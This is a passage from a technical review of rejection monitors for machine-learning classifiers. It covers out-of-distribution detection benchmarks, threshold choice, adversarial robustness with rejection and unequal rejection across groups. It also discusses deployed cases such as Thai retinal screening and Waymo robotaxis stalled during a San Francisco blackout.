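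| Reference between neighbouring electrodes | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.996 |
| Slow waves removed below 8 hertz | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.872 |
| Fast waves removed above 15 hertz | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.990 |

The softmax score was close to chance for most changes. The most obvious generative score is likelihood, the probability that the second network assigns to a recording. It failed badly on smoothed signals because the network assigns higher probability to simple signals than to ordinary EEG. Flat pieces got the highest likelihood, so a monitor based on this score could accept a disconnected electrode as normal. SITN avoided this fault but was weaker on mild changes, reaching only 0.604 when the filter removed waves below 2 hertz.

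Bomatter and Gouk then built a monitor that answers only if an input passes both tests. For SITN, they chose a threshold that should reject 1% of familiar inputs. For the softmax score, they adjusted the shares to match the network's accuracy on familiar data, then rejected any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. They didn't need altered recordings to set either threshold. The mixed test included every unaltered piece and a copy of each at the sampling rate of 200. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

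| Rejection method | Clean: coverage | Clean: accuracy | Mixed: coverage | Mixed: accuracy | Mixed: errors avoided per 1,000 | Mixed: correct answers withheld per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% | 0 | 0 |
| SITN only | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% | 229 | 276 |
| Softmax only | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% | 51 | 57 |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% | 256 | 307 |

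Each score alone misses one kind of error. SITN rejects almost every altered piece, which restores accuracy to its level on clean EEG. But its score doesn't take the labelling task into account, so it accepts EEG that looks ordinary but is ambiguous, and about one in five accepted answers is still wrong. The softmax score catches some of those ambiguous cases, but it is often high for wrong labels on altered EEG. The network labelled only about 55% of the altered pieces correctly, yet the coverage figures imply that the softmax test accepted about 90% of them, compared with 88% of clean pieces.

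The combined monitor accepts only about one altered piece in 200, so its 84.1% accuracy on mixed data comes almost entirely from clean recordings. Rejecting altered pieces is sensible when the network's answers on them are barely better than chance, but a more useful fallback would be a technician who notices the wrong sampling rate, converts the recording and runs it again.

The full comparison of coverage and accuracy includes only this change, at its strongest setting and with half of the inputs altered. Other changes can do less harm, and filtering affected accuracy less in a second set of recordings, labelled for dementia and milder cognitive decline. SITN still detected the strongest removal of fast waves almost perfectly, so a monitor using it would probably reject many recordings that the network could label about as well as without the filtering.

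A small experiment with nine people shows the same problem. Bomatter and Gouk trained a network on one person's EEG to tell whether that person was imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. SITN rated all eight other people as unfamiliar. Accuracy fell considerably for six of them, but for the other two it was higher than for the person in the training data. Rejecting everyone SITN rated as unfamiliar would therefore have excluded the two people for whom the network worked best. The softmax score correctly ranked those two as the least unusual, but it ranked someone for whom the network did worse than chance as the third least unusual.

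### Dropping one sensor and carrying on

A machine with several sensors can sometimes reject one bad reading and still act, much as Wang and colleagues' steering system might discard one of its three networks. Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Detect, Reject, Correct*, tested this idea on a simulated robot arm that pushes a square peg into a hole with one millimetre of clearance. The robot receives colour images, depth images and force readings, along with the position and speed of its own arm. Its software handles a corrupted sensor in three steps:

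1. Detect. A network combines all the readings into one list of numbers, z, and tries to reconstruct each reading from it. A large reconstruction error suggests that a reading is corrupted. If several look corrupted, the software picks the one whose error is furthest above its usual level, measured in standard deviations.
2. Reject. The software discards that reading completely.
3. Correct. It computes a new list, z′, from the remaining sensors and uses it to control the arm.

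The last step works because the researchers dropped one random sensor at each training step. They penalised the squared distance ‖z − z′‖² between the lists produced with and without that sensor, so the network learned to make the two nearly the same. It only has to recover the information that the robot uses to act, not the missing image.

Lee and colleagues corrupted one sensor at a time, for example by placing black boxes over the image, rotating depth images or setting force readings to zero. With clean readings, the robot inserted the peg in 96.7% of trials. The detection column gives the probability that a corrupted reading was scored as more suspicious than a normal one.

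| Corrupted sensor | Detection | Success using the corrupted reading | Success after dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 0.98 | 29.3% | 80.7% |
| Depth image | 1.00 | 0.7% | 82.0% |
| Force | 0.97 | 81.3% | 78.0% |

Dropping a corrupted depth image raised the success rate from almost zero to 82%, and the robot did not have to stop and wait for help. Dropping corrupted force readings did not help, probably because the robot relied mostly on its camera. Force readings were still valuable as a backup. A version trained without them succeeded only 44.7% of the time after dropping a corrupted depth image.

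Good detection was not enough without a good replacement for the corrupted reading. An older design for handling missing sensors detected corrupted colour images almost as well, at 0.97, and succeeded in every trial with clean readings. With corrupted images, it succeeded in 50.0% of trials if it kept using them and in 8.7% if it dropped them. Dropping the image changed its list of numbers so much that the robot no longer acted sensibly.

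The results come from a simulation with only one corrupted sensor at a time, and the researchers set the detection thresholds using corrupted examples. The method also requires the other sensors to be intact and to hold much of the same information. The colour and depth images came from the same camera, so a knock to its mount could corrupt both, but the software would drop only one.

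## Benchmarks and stress tests of the rejection mechanism

Many monitors reject an input because it looks unfamiliar, on the assumption that a model fails on unfamiliar inputs and works on familiar ones. But in the EEG experiment with nine people, the network worked best for two people whose recordings looked unfamiliar by the OOD score. Benchmarks with many datasets show how often the assumption fails and whether these failures change which monitor looks best.

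### Catching unfamiliar inputs and catching errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argued that designers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. To show how this differs from judging it by OOD detection, they imagined a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar input and accepts every familiar one. They could work out its decisions without building it, because a benchmark's labels mark each input as familiar or unfamiliar.

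The 54 tests covered two network designs and three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. Each dataset was paired with three sets of new classes, three corruptions (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three kinds of adversarial change. In more than half of the tests with new classes, a perfect out-of-distribution detector missed over 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images, which such a detector should accept. With corruptions and adversarial changes, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

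Guérin and colleagues report the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network at several brightness levels. The counts below are calculated from those figures, assuming a mixture of 1,000 clean photographs, of which the network gets 937 right, and 1,000 unfamiliar ones.

| Unfamiliar half | Network's accuracy on it | Errors the perfect detector catches | Right answers it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 80.4% | 196 of 259 (76%) | 804 |
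| Brightness factor 3 | 55.2% | 448 of 511 (88%) | 552 |
| Brightness factor 4 | 37.9% | 621 of 684 (91%) | 379 |
| New classes | 0% | 1,000 of 1,063 (94%) | 0 |

At factor 2, the detector withholds about four correct answers for every wrong one, even though it makes no detection errors.

The choice of target also changes which real monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in pairs. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the hidden-layer values of the training images and rejects any input whose values fall outside. It clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar inputs. ReAct, which caps unusually large hidden-layer values before computing another score, also showed its clearest advantage when the target was errors. For every monitor except Outside-the-Box, the study used the threshold that worked best on the test,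 which operators cannot know in advance.

Their argument leads to a small practical improvement, which is to fit the monitor only to training images that the network classifies correctly. Designers usually include the few it gets wrong. One CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of those lay far from the rest of their class, which stretched the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified images out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at about 68%.

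The argument for detecting unfamiliar inputs is that a network's answers on them are unreliable, however confident the network is. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Monitizer*, which describes a software tool for tuning and comparing monitors. Their example is a road-sign network trained on pictures from Nevada and then shown a sign in the rain, a European sign or a billboard with an elephant. A correct answer on such an image may be luck, so a test that counts it as a success credits the network with a result it may not repeat on the next image.

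At brightness factor 2, the network was right 80.4% of the time, which luck cannot explain, because guessing among ten classes would be right only about 10% of the time. But we know this only because someone tested labelled photographs at that brightness. Operators who meet an untested fault have no such figure, and unfamiliarity may be their only warning. Counting errors is therefore the better test when labelled examples of the corruption exist, and the argument from luck is strongest when they do not. Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping unfamiliar images in the tests and counting the errors on them.

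### The dispute over corrupted photographs

The two views conflict most over corrupted inputs, which look unfamiliar but still have a right answer. A "full-spectrum" benchmark combines clean photographs, altered photographs of the same classes and photographs of unknown classes. A detector should reject only the unknown classes, so rejecting a blurred dog counts as a mistake. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), who benchmark about 40 detection methods in *OpenOOD v1.5*, justify this rule by arguing that a person asked to sort dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and that rejecting it wastes whatever ability the classifier has to recognise it.

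In other tests, the detector is supposed to flag corrupted images, such as a blurred photograph of a dog. Azeem and colleagues count images with added noise, changed contrast or inverted colours as out-of-distribution if the distortion is strong enough. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) evaluates a detector by how well it separates clean ImageNet photographs from corrupted ones. With one of the paper's detection scores, a photograph with altered contrast ranked as more unusual than a clean one 80% of the time at severity 1 and 88% at severity 5. For altered brightness, the figure was 59% at severity 2 and 54% at severity 5, so a stronger corruption is not always easier to detect.

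A hypothetical example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 clean and 1,000 blurred photographs of known animals, and 1,000 photographs of unknown animals. Without rejection, the classifier would label 940 of the clean photographs and 800 of the blurred ones correctly. The detector rejects 50 clean photographs, including 30 that the classifier would label correctly, and 900 blurred ones, including 710 that it would label correctly. The last three columns count the detector's good decisions under each rule.

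| Photographs | Accepted | Rejected | Rule: flag anything unfamiliar | Rule: full-spectrum | Rule: flag errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, known animals | 950 | 50 | 950 | 950 | 930 |
| Blurred, known animals | 100 | 900 | 900 | 100 | 280 |
| Unknown animals | 100 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 1,150 | 1,850 | 2,750 (92%) | 1,950 (65%) | 2,110 (70%) |

The detector scores very well under the first rule and poorly under the full-spectrum rule, although it made the same 3,000 decisions. Suppose the blur is so heavy that the classifier gets only 200 of the blurred photographs right, and that 150 of those 200 are among the 900 the detector rejects. The first two scores do not change, because neither depends on the classifier. The score for flagging errors rises to 88%, because most of the rejections now prevent a mistake.

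Detectors perform much worse under the full-spectrum rule. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against unknown classes that are hard to tell from the known ones. With only clean photographs in the familiar set, the softmax score rated an image from an unknown class as more suspicious than one from a known class 76.0% of the time. This fell to 60.8% when they added corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs to the familiar set. Most of the other methods also lost more than ten percentage points. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on artificially varied images helped, and the best score with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, was 69.7%.

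However, the full-spectrum rule does not measure the safety of a classifier that copes poorly with corruption. The ResNet-50 was right on only 54.4% of this extended set of familiar images. A detector that was perfect by the rule would accept all of them, and nearly half of the classifier's answers would be wrong. The rule suits a designer who wants to find new classes or whose classifier copes well with corruption.

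A worse problem with benchmarks that leave out altered images is that a detector can do well on them for the wrong reason. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested a score based on simple image statistics from a network's early layers, which responds to covariate shift and ignores classes. On an older benchmark with handwritten digits as the familiar set, the score was almost perfect and beat all the earlier methods. The detector could separate the unfamiliar images because they came from a different collection, without recognising an unknown class.

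Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* to separate the two effects. They took images from the same larger collection as ImageNet's, so that the style matched, but chose classes outside the standard 1,000. They then spent 26 hours removing doubtful cases by hand, such as violas and violins, which are almost impossible to tell apart in photographs. On the remaining 31,807 images in 637 classes, newer detectors were hardly better than the softmax score at finding new classes.

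The newer detectors also reacted more strongly to a change of style than to a new class, even when both kinds of image were equally far from the training photographs. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the network's answer, but the photograph ranked 38% lower on ViM and 40% lower on ReAct, two newer scores. A monitor that used either score might reject the photograph because of its framing.

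Yang and colleagues also explain why progress on OOD benchmarks does not help catch errors. These benchmarks reward a detector for accepting every familiar image, including those the classifier gets wrong. They found that newer methods gained on earlier benchmarks mainly by accepting more of these misclassified images, which a safety monitor most needs to catch.

Even the line between the two kinds of shift depends on what the network has learned. Yang and colleagues describe a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles, which may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as either a new class or an unusual animal. Counting errors partly avoids this question, because the designers only have to decide which label, if any, would be right for the cat.

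Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, also points out that under the usual measures, a system that rejected every unknown class but labelled everything else at random would get a top score for detection. He favours scoring acceptance and correctness together on clean, corrupted, adversarial and unknown images, with one threshold for all of them. Many benchmarks set a separate threshold for each foreign dataset, which is impossible in deployment because the kind of input is not known in advance.

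### A broad comparison of scores

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from four research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. It tested 13 scores, including softmax probabilities, Monte Carlo dropout, Mahalanobis distance and several methods that train a network to estimate its own confidence. The six datasets included house numbers, wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. The tests used clean images, corrupted images, images of unseen subtypes of known classes (such as new breeds of an animal) and images of new classes.

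None of the specialised methods beat the softmax baseline across this range. On the smaller networks, averaging the baseline over 50 dropout runs lowered its average selective risk on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 9.3% to 8.1%. The same averaging raised the risk from 1.0% to 1.8% on a vision transformer, a larger network pretrained on ImageNet.

The transformer's results show why OOD methods had looked better in their own field. The table gives the transformer's selective risk averaged over all coverages. The new classes come from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

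| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 with new classes | CIFAR-100 with new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.98% | 6.9% | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.60% | 8.3% | 18.5% | 22.2% |

Mahalanobis distance did better on new classes and worse on corrupted inputs. Jaeger and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each score, so some of the difference may come from the classifier. The classifier mattered much more than the score. With the softmax score on corrupted CIFAR-10, the figure was 0.98% for the transformer and 9.3% for the smaller network.

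Results from 2025 and 2026 limit this conclusion in two ways. On ImageNet-C, the logit margin and Heng and Soh's comparison of right with wrong answers beat the softmax score. In the EEG test, the softmax score missed most of the errors on altered recordings because the network remained confident in its wrong answers. The softmax score is therefore a strong default for corruptions that a classifier partly withstands, but a poor choice for faults that make the classifier confidently wrong.

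Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can degrade the softmax score. When a network is very confident, many of its scores are so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, which leaves those answers tied. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the transformer ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85.9% of the time with standard 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax step also reduces the problem. If a new method beats a rounded softmax score, the rounding may account for its whole advantage.

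The measure that Jaeger and colleagues used has a flaw, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set out to correct. At very low coverage the system gives only a few answers, so a single confident mistake raises the selective risk enormously. Suppose a monitor ranks N inputs from most to least confident, and the one at position k is wrong. Its contribution to the average selective risk is

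(1/N) · (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N).

With 1,000 inputs, a mistake ranked first counts about eleven times as much as one ranked 500th. Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. A mistake ranked kth among N inputs then contributes (N − k + 1)/N², so the first counts only twice as much as the 500th. With the same 13 scores, the new measure changed the ranking of methods on five of the same six datasets. Small differences in the earlier comparison therefore deserve little weight.

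Azeem and colleagues tested 19 scores on a network for handwritten digits, and their results seem to show even less agreement between methods. GradNorm, which is based on how strongly an input would push the network's weights to change, rated noisy digits as more unusual than clean ones 89% of the time, the best result of all. But when the colours were inverted, it rated the altered digits as more familiar every time.

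Part of the disagreement may be a programming error. Energy and the largest logit are almost the same quantity, because the largest logit dominates the energy formula. Yet their results are 65% and 35% for noise, 41% and 59% for contrast, and 21% and 79% for inversion. Each pair adds up to 100%, as would happen if the software reversed one of the scores. A reversal would not explain GradNorm's conflicting results, since it would only turn 89% and 0% into 11% and 100%.

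### Setting a threshold before the fault is known

Most of these comparisons average over every possible threshold, but a deployed monitor needs one. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how to choose it when nobody knows which fault will occur. They used the same three familiar datasets and nine kinds of unfamiliar image as Guérin and colleagues, with four monitors on two network designs. For each of the 216 combinations, they set the threshold on one of four collections:

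- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the fault that the test would use;
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight faults;
- ordinary images and examples of all nine faults.

Rejection thresholds worked best when they were set using examples of the fault the system would later face. Examples of the other eight faults did not work as well, and adding examples of that fault to them made no measurable difference because it was too small a part of the mixture. When the fault is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on ordinary images alone.

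They explain the result with one example, a mixture of eight very different faults. Some visibly change an image but leave the answer right, while others are barely visible but make it wrong. The scores of right and wrong answers therefore spread out and overlap, and the best threshold for the mixture does not work well for any single fault. Faults closely related to the expected one might work better, but this was not tested.

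The recommendation also depends on what the threshold is supposed to maximise. Dang and colleagues first tried F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that were errors. In 116 of 864 trials, this led the monitor to reject everything. If 70% of the tuning images are errors, for example, rejecting them all gives an F1 of 0.82. They then used the g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of right answers accepted).

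A monitor that rejects everything accepts no right answers, so its g-mean is zero. On ordinary images, thresholds chosen this way gave a better balance than the common threshold that accepts 95% of right answers.

A monitor can have a good g-mean and still reject far more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a network gets 60 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and the monitor rejects 80% of the errors and accepts 80% of the right answers. The g-mean is 0.8, but the monitor catches 48 errors and withholds 188 right answers. Under Chow's rule, which assigns penalties to errors and rejections, these 236 rejections are worthwhile only if the penalty for a rejection is less than about a fifth of the penalty for an error. Operators who know their penalties should use them to evaluate monitors instead of the g-mean.

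A formal guarantee on error does not protect against unknown faults. Jaeger and colleagues used Geifman and El-Yaniv's method to set rejection thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with a maximum error of 15%. The error stayed within this limit on clean photographs but exceeded it as corruption increased, as the theory predicts. They suggest that operators use such tests to learn how far the error might exceed the limit under the faults the operators expect.

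### Deliberate attack

Good results on ImageNet-C are not evidence that a monitor is secure against attack, because common corruptions don't target its weaknesses. An attacker can search for inputs that produce both a wrong answer and a reassuring score. Zhang and colleagues warn that an OOD detector gives an attacker one more component to target, and that existing detectors are easy to defeat. In Jung and Lau's experiment, a stronger attack made eight networks agree on wrong answers, so disagreement between them no longer gave a warning.

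Detecting an altered input sounds easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two are closely related. Suppose a system answers clean inputs correctly, and for every change up to size ε it either rejects the input or still answers correctly. This system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects:

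1. Take an input y that differs from some clean input x by at most ε/2.
2. Search all inputs within ε/2 of y for one that the system accepts, and give that input's label. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within range.
3. The input it finds lies within ε of x, so its label is correct.

The new classifier withstands every change up to ε/2. The search would take far too long to run, so the result is useful mainly for checking claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built, which is a strong reason to doubt those claims.

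Rejection also looks more effective against attacks when a test doesn't penalise it. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier work for counting the rejection of any altered input as a success. By this measure, one earlier method reached 75.5% accuracy under attack while rejecting 1.8% of clean handwritten digits. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change one-twentieth of the largest size allowed could make it reject the image, so anyone able to make tiny changes could stop such a system from answering.

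Chen and colleagues therefore charge for rejections according to the size r of the change. One version of the charge is

(1 − r/ε)^t,

which is 1 for a clean input and falls to 0 at the largest change, ε. A higher t makes it fall faster. On CIFAR-10, a method they designed for such charges reduced the combined loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

They also proved how much rejection can help when there are two classes. Suppose the system must answer correctly for changes up to αε, where α is between 0 and 1, and may reject larger ones up to ε. With the best choice of a constant in their theorem, such a system can be built from an ordinary classifier that withstands changes up to (1 + α)ε/2. If the system may reject any altered input (α = 0), the classifier only needs to withstand changes up to ε/2, which matches the factor of two in Tramèr's result.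 If the system may never reject an altered input (α = 1), the classifier must withstand changes up to the full ε, so rejection gives no advantage.

A sliding penalty for rejection could also work for common corruptions, with the severity level in place of r. The penalty would then be almost as large for rejecting a slightly blurred image of a dog as for rejecting a clear one, but small for rejecting one where thick fog hides the dog. This would avoid the all-or-nothing choice in the dispute over full-spectrum tests, although operators can get much of the same information by counting errors and rejections at each severity level.

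### Unequal rejection across groups

Rejection can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), by Jones and colleagues, found that this happens when a model relies on a misleading pattern in its training data. Suppose most training photographs of dogs show grass and most photographs of wolves show snow. The network may learn to use the background. For dogs in snow, it can then be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

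In the invented example below, a network classifies 900 photographs with the usual background and 100 with the unusual one. A monitor rejects the 100 least confident answers.

| Photographs | Right before rejection | Rejected (right / wrong) | Right after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 855 of 900 (95.0%) | 30 / 30 | 825 of 840 (98.2%) |
| Unusual background | 60 of 100 (60.0%) | 30 / 10 | 30 of 60 (50.0%) |
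| All | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) | 60 / 40 | 855 of 900 (95.0%) |

With the monitor, average accuracy rises by 3.5 percentage points, but accuracy on the unusual photographs falls by ten points, and the gap between the groups widens from 35 points to about 48. The monitor also rejects 40% of the unusual photographs and fewer than 7% of the others. If the groups were patients instead of dogs, one group would get fewer and less reliable answers.

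A stricter threshold would not help the smaller group here, because its wrong answers tend to score higher than its right ones. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise how often the monitor rejects inputs from each, but it cannot fix a bad ranking within a group.

The remedy that Jones and colleagues tested changes the model's training instead. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that summarises their work, notes that a model's accuracy before any rejection strongly indicates how large the disparity will become. They therefore used group distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which a large group dominates. This method minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

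minimise, over all models, the largest of L(1), L(2), …, L(G),

where L(g) is the average loss in group g and G is the number of groups. When the resulting models were about equally accurate for every group at full coverage, rejection worked well.

The method requires a group label for each training example, and Jones and colleagues identify training with fewer labels as an open problem. They also studied only accuracy, leaving open what share of rejections would be fair for each group. A corruption that affects one group more than another, such as poor lighting in some hospitals' scans, could produce the same kind of gap even if there were none on clean images. Operators can check for this by measuring coverage and selective risk for each group at each severity level.

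## Deployed systems, practitioner surveys and safety assurance

Most laboratory tests do not measure what happens after a monitor rejects an input. In a clinic or on a street, someone then has to handle it, and that burden can determine whether rejection was worthwhile. Field evidence is scarce, partly because companies treat their rejection rates as confidential. The most detailed accounts are of eye screening in Thailand and robotaxis in San Francisco.

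### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Google developed a deep-learning system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so there were already too few specialists to take the cases the system couldn't handle.

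Beede and colleagues report that, without the system, a nurse looked at each photograph and then sent it to an eye doctor, usually elsewhere. Nurses could often tell that a retina was abnormal but not how severe the disease was. They emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks and typically had results one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message, and the answer usually took days.

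Google's eye-screening system could give a result during the visit only if the photograph passed a quality threshold. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans, whereas the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye.

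Unlike an uncertainty score or an OOD score, a quality threshold tests whether the photograph is good enough to judge. The refusal rate does not show how many refused photographs a specialist could have read. The nurses' opinion suggests that some were readable, but the nurses varied in their skill at reading them.

The fallback was also worse than the older routine in one way, because patients had to travel after a refusal instead of having their photographs sent to the specialist. Sending refused photographs to the remote doctors first might have saved some of those trips.

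A larger Thai trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients screened in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, because of eye disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. The 31.5% is therefore only an upper limit on the share referred for image quality. It also counts patients, whereas the figure from the eleven clinics counts images. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy, but this result cannot be placed on a risk–coverage curve without a separate refusal rate.

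MDedge, a medical news site, reported in 2024 on a Temple University study in which photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, which used a photographer trained for the task. The same threshold would therefore turn away more patients in primary care, where screening is meant to reach people who do not already see an eye doctor. The difference also suggests that clinics could reduce rejections by training staff, improving the lighting and retaking photographs, options that tests with artificial blur and noise leave out.

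### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

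According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for assistance rose well above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections until an assistant answered. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and began to park its cars or recall them to depots.

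Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the Commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. A summary by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) gives the total as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is for stops, about two per car. At two minutes or more each, the stops total at least 53 hours.

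The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings involved no long stop. The minority still did harm, because a stationary car blocks whoever is behind it. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026):

- A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.
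- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.
- City agencies recorded 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had already suspended its service, but ending new trips did not immediately clear the streets. SFMTA considers its count incomplete because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

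Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The staffing figures support his reading. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which allows an average of 1.4 minutes of attention per car each hour. That is more than enough when few cars need help at once, but a single event can cause hundreds to request it within minutes.

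No public figure shows how often cars ask for help on an ordinary day. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In its reply, which Markey's office released with the others, Waymo wrote that an answer takes seconds on average and that cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant responds. Even correct averages can give little warning of a surge in requests.

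### A request for help is not a low score

The stopped cars resembled a rejection system in that they withheld a decision on a difficult case and passed it to a person, but a low-confidence score did not trigger the handover. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars request help in ambiguous situations where more context may be useful, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". The company calls this a redundancy.

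When a rule makes cars request confirmation in a certain type of situation, the number of requests rises in proportion to how often cars meet that situation. If half the signals in a district go dark, requests multiply even if the cars handle every dark signal correctly. A better-calibrated confidence score would not have prevented the backlog as long as the confirmation rule stayed in place. The requests may also have depended partly on the cars' confidence, since Waymo's filing describes the waiting cars as handling "uncertainty" cautiously, and the company has not published the exact trigger.

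A dark traffic light is also not a common corruption, because it changes what the driver should do. The San Francisco incident is therefore evidence about fallbacks, not about how well any score works on degraded images. The lesson about fallbacks still applies, because fog or a faulty software update would also affect many cars at once.

Waymo's fixes address this shared cause. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there more context and reduces the number of requests. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, much as Bar-Shalom and colleagues' window-based detector responds to a cluster of low scores.

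Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, pointed out that robotaxis were also blocking each other, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Remote assistance that handles each car independently is poorly suited to that.

### What a surge does to a queue

A fallback can fail quickly. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs an hour and normally rejects 2% of them, sending 200 to human review. If each review takes three minutes, one person can do 20 an hour. Ten people could just keep up, so a careful operator employs twelve, who can handle 240 an hour.

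A storm then degrades the inputs, and the monitor rejects 30%, or 3,000 an hour. While arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog is

backlog after t hours = (arrivals per hour − reviews per hour) · t.

After two hours the backlog is (3,000 − 240) · 2 = 5,520 cases. If staff take cases in order, the last one waits 23 hours. Once the storm is over, the team can handle only 40 extra cases an hour, so it needs 138 hours, almost six days, to clear the backlog. The table shows what a larger team would achieve.

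| Reviewers | Reviews per hour | Share of time busy on a normal day | Backlog after a two-hour storm | Time to clear it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 240 | 83% | 5,520 | 138 hours |
| 30 | 600 | 33% | 4,800 | 12 hours |
| 75 | 1,500 | 13% | 3,000 | 2.3 hours |
| 150 | 3,000 | 7% | 0 | none |

Only a team that is idle 93% of the time on normal days can handle the storm without delay, and few operators would pay for that much idle time.

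A jump this large is realistic, because the combined monitor in the EEG experiment accepted most clean recordings but rejected nearly all of those with the wrong sampling rate.

An operator could instead cap rejections at the number staff can handle. During the storm, the system would then answer 2,760 of the 3,000 inputs the monitor flags each hour. If half of the 3,000 flagged answers are wrong, the system would make at least 1,260 additional errors an hour, even if all 240 cases that reach a reviewer are errors.

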